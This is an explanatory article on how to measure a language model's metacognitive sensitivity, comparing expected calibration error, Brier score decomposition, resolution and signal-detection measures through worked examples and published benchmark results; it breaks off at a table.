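# Which metric should measure a language model's metacognitive sensitivity

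## What a metric of sensitivity has to keep apart

A large language model can rate, with a number, how likely each of its answers is to be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well those numbers separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The term comes from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists have long run experiments that ask people to rate their confidence after each answer.

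Sensitivity is useful because it lets a person who works with the model check only the doubtful answers, but it is hard to measure. Researchers use expected calibration error, Brier scores, AUROC, selective risk curves, meta-d' and several information measures, and these can rank the same models in opposite orders. Much of the trouble is that scores can also depend on the model's overall confidence, how often it is right, and how hard the questions are.

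### Confidence, correctness and the terms built on them

Every one of these metrics is computed from two columns of data. One holds confidence, meaning any number attached to an answer that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. The other holds correctness, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correctness column depends on how the answers are graded, and no choice of metric can repair grading errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that an automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence.

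The standard terms come from Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014). Metacognitive bias is a tendency to report high or low confidence overall, regardless of whether the answers are correct, and its simplest measure is the average confidence rating. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to what performance on the task would allow.

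Calibration, a term from forecasting research, is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. It can differ from bias, though many authors treat the two as one thing. Two models that both average 90% confidence have the same bias, but if one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, only the second is overconfident. Fleming and Lau list "reliability" as a synonym for sensitivity, but in work on the Brier score it means calibration error.

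Measuring metacognitive sensitivity implies nothing about inner experience. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calls its approach "strictly instrumental" and makes no claim about whether a model really monitors itself. Cacioli likewise requires only a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, not a second system that monitors the first, and cites animal research as a precedent. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found that others use the term more loosely, for almost any reflection on or revision of a model's output. It also records the sceptical view that language models have no real cognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text, but a metric computed from confidence and correctness has the same value whether or not that view is right.

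Even in people, we can't safely infer awareness from metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau describe a subject who hallucinates a target and wrongly reports it with high confidence. The subject's sensitivity is low, even though the experience was vivid.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. This verbalised confidence, given in words or figures, is available from any chatbot. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Cacioli, for instance, averages their logarithms over the length of the answer. The result is finely graded, but it partly reflects how fluent the answer is. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the sampled answers agree, usually in meaning rather than wording. Finally, they can train a probe, a small classifier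 that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers passed from layer to layer) to predict, for example, whether the answer will be correct.

The sources differ in how much compute and access to the model they need. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), measuring agreement among ten samples takes ten runs of the model, while the other three sources take about one. Probes need the hidden states, which companies with closed models do not release. Of the 27 methods compared in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need some access to the model's internals and the other 11 use only its outputs.

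The four sources do not all measure the same thing. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of them on five small models from the Qwen2.5 family, using factual questions and mathematics problems. Verbalised confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the other two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sample agreement and the probes matched moderately well, which is less surprising because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict that agreement.

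Two measures of verbalised confidence, a rating from 0 to 100 and a choice among five verbal labels, correlated at only 0.126. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 26.8% of those cases the same model declined to answer when it was allowed to pass and wrong answers were penalised.

The choice of confidence source can decide the result before any metric is applied. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, probes reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A sensitivity score therefore describes both a model and one way of reading its confidence, and a poor score may come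 from the method of reading.

### Good sorting with bad calibration, and the reverse

Servajean and Servajean imagine a participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. A threshold between the two ratings perfectly separates correct answers from errors, but the calibration is terrible because the answers rated 99% are never right. Fleming and Lau describe a milder case, in which a person rates correct answers at 90% and errors at 80% but gets only 60% right. Her average confidence is 86%, which is far too high, although her ratings also separate correct answers from errors perfectly.

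Neither calibration nor sensitivity guarantees the other. A model can also be perfectly calibrated with no sensitivity, for example if it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Its confidence is then useless for deciding which answers to trust. This is possible only when the confidence is constant. If a perfectly calibrated model uses both 0.90 and 0.60, its answers at 0.90 are right more often than its answers at 0.60, so it has some sensitivity.

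Three invented models, with 100 answers each, make it possible to compute every metric by hand.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Q | 0.99 | 75 | 70 | 93% |
| Q | 0.90 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| R | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 95% |

P and R are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. R is just right more often. Q is as accurate as P and badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.97 against an accuracy of 0.80, but its confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone with time to check 25 of Q's answers could choose the 25 at 0.90 and find 15 of the 20 errors. Checking 25 of P's answers would find 5 of the 20 errors on average, because P's confidence gives no guidance on which answers to check. Accuracy still matters a good deal, since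 R has five errors before any checking, as many as Q has left after all 25 checks.

Cacioli compares a similar pair of models. One reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is lower for the first model, but only the second model's confidence shows which answers to trust. The first pattern also occurs in practice. When Ghosh and colleagues converted verbalised confidence to probabilities, the values clustered near the overall share of correct answers, so calibration looked good even though the values separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

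Q's problem is also easier to fix. Replacing 0.99 with 0.93 and 0.90 with 0.40 makes Q almost perfectly calibrated on these 100 answers, though a fair test would need new ones. No such replacement helps P, because all its answers have the same number and would still share one afterwards. Li and Steyvers (2025) make the general point in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* that one can often correct calibration after the fact, but sensitivity is hard to improve without changing the model.

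They also worked out when a less accurate AI with higher sensitivity makes the better partner for a human. In their scheme, the final decision follows whichever partner is more likely to be right on each question, so an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones has its answer used mostly when it is right. To test the theory, they paired 20 versions of image classifiers with 200 people. Predicted and actual joint accuracy correlated at 0.92, and some of the less accurate AIs did make better partners.

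### Type 1, type 2 and the criterion

Psychologists call the task itself type 1 and the judgement of whether one's answer was correct type 2. In one experiment by Servajean and Servajean, a model's type 1 task is to decide whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. The model then rates its confidence in that answer from 1 to 5, which is the type 2 task.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, describes the type 1 decision by placing each sentence on a line according to how much evidence it produces for "positive". Positive sentences tend to land further to the right than negative ones, but both kinds scatter in bell curves of the same width, and the curves overlap. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d'. The model answers "positive" when a sentence lands to the right of a point called the criterion.

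Neither quantity is visible, but both follow from two observable rates. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

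c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves.

Suppose two models each classify 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. The first has 84 hits and 16 false alarms, so its d' is 1.99 and its c is 0. The second is more inclined to answer "positive" and has 98 hits and 50 false alarms, so its d' is 2.05 and its c is −1.03. The two models tell positive from negative sentences about equally well. They differ almost entirely in where they put their criterion, and this leaves the second model with an accuracy of 74%, against 84% for the first.

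A good metric of metacognitive sensitivity should measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how confident the model tends to be. In the task itself, d' separates ability from bias in the same way. To apply the same approach to confidence, we count a correct answer with high confidence as a type 2 hit and a wrong answer with high confidence as a type 2 false alarm. Q has a type 2 hit rate of 70 out of 80 and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 5 out of 20. However, Fleming and Lau explain that a d' computed from type 2 rates still shifts with bias, because if the type 1 evidence follows two equal bell curves, the evidence behind correct and incorrect answers does not.

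Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on d', which is why a separate concept of efficiency is needed. If d' is zero, every correct answer in a two-choice task is a lucky guess, and no confidence rating based on the same evidence could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Better evidence for the answer gives confidence ratings more information to draw on. Servajean and Servajean conclude that a difference in sensitivity between two models may result entirely from a difference in d'.

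### Four tests for a metric

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) lists the properties a measure should have. It should be valid, precise and repeatable, and it should not depend on three nuisance variables: task performance, bias towards one of the two responses, and metacognitive bias. Language models call for a slightly different list, since their benchmarks often mix easy and hard questions and many of their answers are free text. Before any of these properties are tested, a metric has to score Q above P and R, because otherwise it does not measure sensitivity.

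The first test is whether the score stays the same when confidence is only shifted or stretched. Subtracting 0.30 from each of Q's confidence ratings, or spreading them out to 0.93 and 0.40, leaves the same 15 errors in the less confident group. Rahnev argues for this independence on the grounds that people can choose to use the upper or lower part of a scale, and that choice doesn't reflect their ability. The test applies only if different ratings stay different. If a model's ratings all end up at 100, they no longer distinguish between its answers, and the score should fall.

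Sensitivity also differs from accuracy. Neither P nor R has any sensitivity, so a metric that scores R higher is rewarding correct answers. Models whose confidence does sort right answers from wrong ones are a harder case, because a higher d' makes sorting easier. Whether a metric should correct for that depends on its purpose. A company choosing a model to deploy may care only how well the confidence sorts answers, whatever the cause, but a researcher testing whether a change in training improved self-monitoring needs to control for accuracy.

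A metric may also respond to the mix of easy and hard questions. If a model gives high confidence to easy-looking questions and low confidence to hard-looking ones, its confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones well on a mixed benchmark, even if it doesn't within either group. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) describes the same problem in experiments on people, where procedures that keep adjusting the difficulty can inflate measured metacognitive efficiency because participants can use difficulty as a cue.

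The last test is whether the metric applies to open-ended answers. A question such as who wrote a certain novel has one right answer and many wrong ones, rather than two kinds of stimulus to tell apart, so d' and the criterion have no clear meaning. Rahnev used only two-choice data because most measures of metacognition apply only to such data. Cacioli, working with open-ended trivia questions, abandoned meta-d' (the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings) for this reason. Servajean and Servajean note that one can still apply the method by relabeling answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but that this may violate its assumptions. The table for P, Q and R contains only confidence and correctness, so a metric that also needs d' cannot be computed from it without further assumptions about the task.

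## Expected calibration error

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the dominant calibration metric in machine learning. Papers on language models routinely report it.

### The computation

To compute ECE, researchers group the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin they take the mean confidence, the share of correct answers and the gap between the two. ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

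ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence − share correct|

A score of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Here is the computation for the three invented models, with one bin for each confidence level.

| Model | Confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
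| Q | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.933 | 0.057 | 0.0425 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| R | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

P and R score 0, and Q scores 0.1675. This metric therefore ranks P and R best and Q worst, even though Q's confidence can be used to find most of its errors, while P's and R's confidence is no help in telling which of their answers are right.

Q's ECE is also the difference between its average confidence, 0.9675, and its accuracy, 0.80. This is true of any model that is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. The ECE of a model that is overconfident in every bin therefore measures only its average overconfidence, not how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

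Relabelling Q's two confidence levels as 0.93 and 0.40 lowers its ECE to 0.0025 and leaves the order of its answers unchanged. Relabelling both levels as 0.80 lowers the ECE to 0. The second change scores slightly better, even though Q's confidence no longer distinguishes its doubtful answers from the rest.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the confidence signal with the lowest ECE also had the lowest resolution. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards differences between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy.

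ECE and AUROC sometimes agree. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Both metrics ranked the models in the same order, apart from one tie in ECE. The formula for ECE doesn't guarantee this agreement, so it may not hold for other models or questions.

### How accuracy lowers the error

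A model that always states 0.95 confidence has an ECE of |0.95 − accuracy|. Its ECE is 0.55 if it answers 40% of the questions correctly, 0.25 at 70%, and 0 at 95%. Its calibration appears to improve, although it has only learned more answers.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can yield a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. On a hard test, the same confidence yields a very high ECE. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The model got 15.7% of the questions right, and its verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.783, the same as if it had stated 94% confidence on every question.

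ECE also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, and is right on all of the easy questions but only 60% of the hard ones. Its ECE is 0 on an even mix of the two and 0.20 on either kind alone.

### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Accuracy affects expected calibration error enough to explain a real trend. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions screened to exclude those that leading models could already answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each tested model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

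The benchmark uses a variant of ECE, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This metric squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Q's RMS error is 0.255 if its two levels are in separate bins. For a model with constant confidence, RMS error and ECE are identical.

In the makers' results, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, and the later GPT-5 had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50 points. The error fell by 39 points while accuracy rose by 23, so the improvement may go beyond accuracy. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an accuracy of 21.6%, still had an error of 72 points, so a few pairs of models aren't enough to tell.

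The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, updated in September 2026, gives calibration errors for 53 models. The averages below come from its rows.

| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 22 | 6.3 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4 | 60.5 | 78.9 |
| Over 30% | 11 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 85.7 |

From the weakest group to the strongest, accuracy rises by about 35 points and calibration error falls by about the same amount. In a linear fit to all 53 models, the error falls by 1.02 points for each point of accuracy gained, with a standard error of 0.09. If confidence were constant, it would fall by exactly 1 point, so the overall trend is no steeper than rising accuracy alone would produce. Models that always reported 86% confidence would show almost the same drop between the two end groups, although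 the middle group's error is somewhat lower than theirs would be.

Individual models still differ a great deal. Two models with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% have calibration errors of 20 and 51. Accuracy can't explain that difference, but the first model isn't necessarily better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since it may just state lower confidence.

OpenAI's o3 had an error of only 34, far below that of earlier models, and lower confidence seems to explain most of the difference. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that o3's confidence was spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, with no strong visible relation to accuracy. When they replaced its confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36, so the real ratings were not significantly better. For the older o1, random numbers would have cut the error from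 83 to 45.

Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that they get almost entirely right.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 |
| GSM8K | o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
| GSM8K | o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

By this metric, o3 is much better than o1 on the hard questions and much worse on the easy ones. o1's average confidence hardly changes between the two tests, and its calibration error drops by 79 points because the questions get easier. The wording of the prompt also affects the error. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy barely changed.

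These errors now affect safety assessments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests for high-risk behaviours, including one for miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. An overconfident model will look safer on that test if it learns more of the answers while its confidence stays the same.

### Bins, clusters and repairs

The number of bins alone can change the ECE. Suppose Q had stated 0.88 instead of 0.99 and 0.81 instead of 0.90. With ten bins, both levels fall in the bin from 0.80 to 0.90, so the ECE is the difference between the average confidence of 0.8625 and the average accuracy of 0.80, which is 0.0625. With fifteen bins, the two levels fall in different bins, so the underconfidence at 0.88 no longer offsets the overconfidence at 0.81, and the ECE of the same 100 answers is 0.1425.

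Ten and fifteen bins are both common choices for computing ECE, and the choice can affect the gap between two methods. Ghosh and colleagues computed ECE both ways on 842 questions. With ten bins, verbalised confidence and the probe scored almost the same, at 0.0326 and 0.0338. With fifteen, the scores were 0.0366 and 0.0500.

A drawback of narrow bins is that each holds fewer answers, so chance alone can produce a gap. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.80 and has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would average about 0.03 over many tests of 100 questions and about 0.10 over many tests of ten. Absolute gaps never cancel, so this noise always raises the score, and splitting the same answers among more bins raises it further.

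Verbalised confidence adds another difficulty because models use few of the available values. In Dai and Wang's experiment, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Dai and Wang conclude that the sparse and empty bins make calibration estimates unreliable. But sparse bins carry little weight, so the larger problem may be that the score depends mostly on two or three values.

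Expected calibration error can also depend on which bin includes a value that falls on an edge, a detail papers seldom discuss. The fact-checking paper's formula groups 0.90 with the values just below it, while Leznik's bins group it with the values above. This choice determines the bin for 36% of LLaMA-4-Maverick's answers, because the model gave 90% confidence on that share of the questions.

One repair is to give every bin the same number of answers, as in the adaptive calibration error that *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes. *AssertBench* (2025) similarly sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of 50. This avoids nearly empty bins, but it can't spread out tied values. With ten equal-sized bins, at least five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would contain only answers with a confidence of 100, and the division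 of answers among those bins would be arbitrary.

SmoothECE has no bins, so a small change in confidence can't push an answer across a bin edge. It averages the gaps over neighbouring confidence values, giving nearer answers more weight. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses it because it is continuous and has no settings to choose. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside ordinary ECE. Leznik's SMECE, despite its similar name, is for labels that are themselves probabilities, such as a radiologist's 70% certainty that a growth is malignant. It compares confidence with the average label instead of the share of correct answers.

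The metric also needs a rule for missing ratings, because models sometimes refuse to answer or give no readable confidence. Leaving those cases out makes a model that refuses mostly on hard questions look better than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count each one as a random choice among the four options, with 25% confidence.

None of these repairs makes ECE a valid measure of sensitivity. P and R still score 0 under SmoothECE. Q still scores 0.1675 because its gaps all have the same sign, and smoothing only spreads them out.

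### The case for calibration

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most benchmarks already provide the necessary correctness labels, so adding a calibration score would take little extra work.

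They argue on practical grounds that people and software act on the confidence they see. A lawyer may accept an invented citation if the model sounds certain, and an automated agent may go ahead when it should have asked. Researchers also rely on confidence when they use one model to grade another or to select training data. They write that AUROC is less interpretable and less useful for deployment, because a model could inflate all its confidence by the same amount without changing its AUROC.

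A measure of sensitivity should have that last property, so the disagreement is partly about what to measure. Their opening example also calls for more than calibration. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure that, as P and R show. They themselves note that predicting the overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero.

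Still, some decisions do need true probabilities. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4, and a withheld answer scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.80. Q's stated confidence is always higher than that, so a system that trusts it gives all 100 answers and scores 80 − 4 × 20 = 0. If the levels are relabelled as 0.93 and 0.40, the system withholds the 25 doubtful answers and scores 70 − 4 × 5 = 50. Calibration adds 50 points here, but only because Q's confidence levels already separated its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. P is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 whether it answers everything or nothing.

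Calibration is also needed whenever someone has to rely on a single confidence score. A doctor with one patient and one answer can't use the fact that the model was less confident about something else. Forecasters are asked for the probability itself, so Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a forecaster needs calibration as well as accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used questions from prediction markets, models averaged 74% to 82% confidence but were right only 65% to 69% of the time. Anyone who bet at those odds would have lost money. Choosing between two models' answers by their confidence also requires 80% to mean the same thing for both models.

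Ranking answers by confidence is enough when a reviewer has time to check a fixed number of answers and wants the most doubtful ones. It is also enough for setting a cut-off, if the user has graded answers to similar questions and can see which level of confidence works. The questions need to be similar because a calibration correction fitted to one set may not work on another. For example, a correction fitted to o1 on GSM8K would turn 100% confidence into about 96%, which would be nearly useless on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model was right 8% of the time.

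Good probabilities also help only if the model or the user acts on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. The models' calibration stayed about the same, but they failed to withhold answers as the penalty rose. In such cases, the user has to apply a confidence cut-off outside the model.

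## The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = average over all answers of (confidence − correctness)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A right answer at 0.90 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. P states 0.80 every time, so each of its 80 right answers adds 0.04 and each of its 20 errors adds 0.64. Dividing the total by 100 answers gives a score of 0.160. The score requires no bins and depends on sensitivity as well as calibration.

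Brier devised the score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau and described it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2. Most work on language models uses a version that runs from 0 to 1.

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, which he worried they would do if they knew how they would be scored. Statisticians now call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe.

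Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, so the expected score is lowest when c equals p. If p is 0.80, stating 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.160, and stating 0.99 gives 0.196. If the score used absolute differences instead of squared ones, stating 0.80 would give an expected score of 0.32 and stating 1.00 would give 0.20, so a model could improve its score by exaggerating its confidence.

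Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. Merging Q's relabelled levels of 0.93 and 0.40 into a single level of 0.80 slightly improves its ECE but worsens its Brier score from 0.107 to 0.160.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. They follow from the equation above in two steps, which *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) traces to Murphy and to an earlier result by Sanders.

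We group the answers by stated confidence. Within each group, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) is (confidence − share correct)² plus share correct × share wrong. The average of the squared term over all groups, weighted by group size, is called reliability. It measures calibration error, so lower is better.

The second step concerns what is left, the average of share correct × share wrong. This is the variance of correctness within the groups. It equals the overall variance minus the variance between the groups, so

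Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers) × (confidence − share correct)²

resolution = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers) × (share correct − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × overall error rate

For Q, reliability is 0.75 × 0.057² + 0.25 × 0.50² = 0.0649, and resolution is 0.75 × 0.133² + 0.25 × 0.40² = 0.0533.

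| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Q | 0.0649 | 0.0533 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| Q, relabelled as 0.93 and 0.40 | 0.0000 | 0.0533 | 0.160 | 0.107 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the three terms more simply. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Resolution is how much the recalibrated confidence improves on that constant forecast, and reliability is how much worse the original confidence is than the recalibrated one. These comparisons also work for other scores, and according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), every proper score splits into these three parts.

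Q has a worse Brier score than P because its overconfidence raises the score by more than its better sensitivity lowers it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and Q fails that test. The test is fair for someone who has to take the probabilities as stated, but a reviewer who only needs to rank the answers can ignore it.

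### What the total score mixes together

R has by far the best score in the table but no sensitivity. It makes few errors, so the uncertainty term is small. A model that was wrong 95% of the time and always stated 0.05 would get the same score.

A low Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean good calibration either, although researchers often read it that way. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that lower values indicate better calibration, and Sarfati and colleagues describe the score, together with ECE, as a check on whether confidence matches accuracy. In the ConfidenceBench baseline, random guessing on four-choice questions with a stated confidence of 0.25 has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 0.50 scores 0.25, which is worse, even though it is also perfectly calibrated and answers twice as many questions correctly.

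Yates gives an example with two diagnosticians who assess different groups of patients. A has the better Brier score, 0.13 to B's 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. A did worse than someone who always stated 10%, while B did slightly better than someone who always stated 45%.

Yates treats uncertainty as something outside the forecaster's control, like the weather. This is only partly true for a language model that rates its own answers. The model doesn't control how difficult the questions are, but the uncertainty term also depends on how many of them it can answer.

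Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which is 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty). P and R both score 0, but Q scores −0.07 because its calibration error still lowers the score.

Training can also improve a model's sensitivity while worsening its total Brier score. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether their own solutions were correct. Qwen-3-1.7B's AUROC rose from 0.408, which is worse than guessing, to 0.637, but its Brier score worsened from 0.255 to 0.323, while accuracy stayed at about 42%. Llama-3-3B's Brier score more than halved, from 0.216 to 0.097, but its AUROC rose only from 0.555 to 0.568. Anyone using the Brier score to judge sensitivity would have chosen the less sensitive version of the Qwen model and greatly overrated the Llama model's improvement.

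### Resolution as a measure of sensitivity

Of the three parts, only resolution measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 0 for P and R and 0.0533 for Q. Relabelling Q's confidence levels doesn't change its resolution, as long as the levels stay distinct. Resolution therefore passes the first test for a metric of sensitivity, which the total score fails.

However, resolution does not depend on whether confidence is higher for right answers or for wrong ones. If Q gave 0.90 to the 75 answers that are mostly right and 0.99 to the 25 that are mostly wrong, its resolution would still be 0.0533. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that perfectly inverted confidence, 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, gets the maximum resolution. The inversion affects the reliability term instead. This matters in practice for models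 such as the untrained Qwen-3-1.7B, whose confidence tended to be higher on its wrong answers.

Yates preferred a different decomposition, based on the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which does show the direction of the relationship between them. Its main component is the difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. For Q this difference is 0.056, but it rises to 0.331 after relabelling, so it depends on how much of the scale the model uses.

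Accuracy is a bigger problem for resolution. Resolution can't exceed the total uncertainty, which is accuracy × error rate. If R's confidence perfectly separated its 95 right answers from its 5 errors, its resolution would be 0.0475. That is lower than Q's 0.0533, even though Q gives its higher confidence level to five wrong answers.

Dividing resolution by its upper limit fixes this comparison. The ratio is 1 for the perfect version of R, 0.0533 ÷ 0.160 = 0.33 for Q, and 0 for both P and the original R. It is the share of the variance in correctness that the confidence levels account for.

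But the ratio still rises with task performance. Suppose an ideal observer does a two-choice task with no bias towards either response, and its confidence is always the exact probability of being correct given its evidence. When its d' rises from 1 to 2, its accuracy rises from 69% to 84% and its ratio rises from about 0.07 to about 0.16. The observer makes full use of its evidence in both cases, so a metric of metacognitive efficiency should give it the same score.

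*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) makes the same distinction for an information measure, dividing it either by the total uncertainty about correctness or by the value that an ideal observer with the same d' would reach. Only the second ratio corrects for performance in the signal-detection sense, and it requires a d', which open-ended questions don't provide.

Resolution also brings back the need for bins. If every answer has its own confidence value, each bin contains one answer that is either right or wrong, and resolution reaches its maximum even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Even with ten bins, chance differences between them raise resolution. If a model with 80% accuracy assigned 100 answers to ten confidence levels at random, its resolution would average about 0.014, roughly a quarter of Q's.

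### Good calibration with half the resolution

Ghosh and colleagues used the decomposition to compare verbalised confidence, a probe and agreement among ten sampled answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions: popular and obscure facts from PopQA, the harder factual questions of SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and task had 500 questions.

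Ghosh and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and verbalised confidence the worst, but the prediction failed. On the full test data, the ECEs were 0.036 for verbalised confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, differences small enough to be due to chance. Each signal's ECE came from a different set of questions, so they then restricted the comparison to the 842 questions that had all three signals.

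| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
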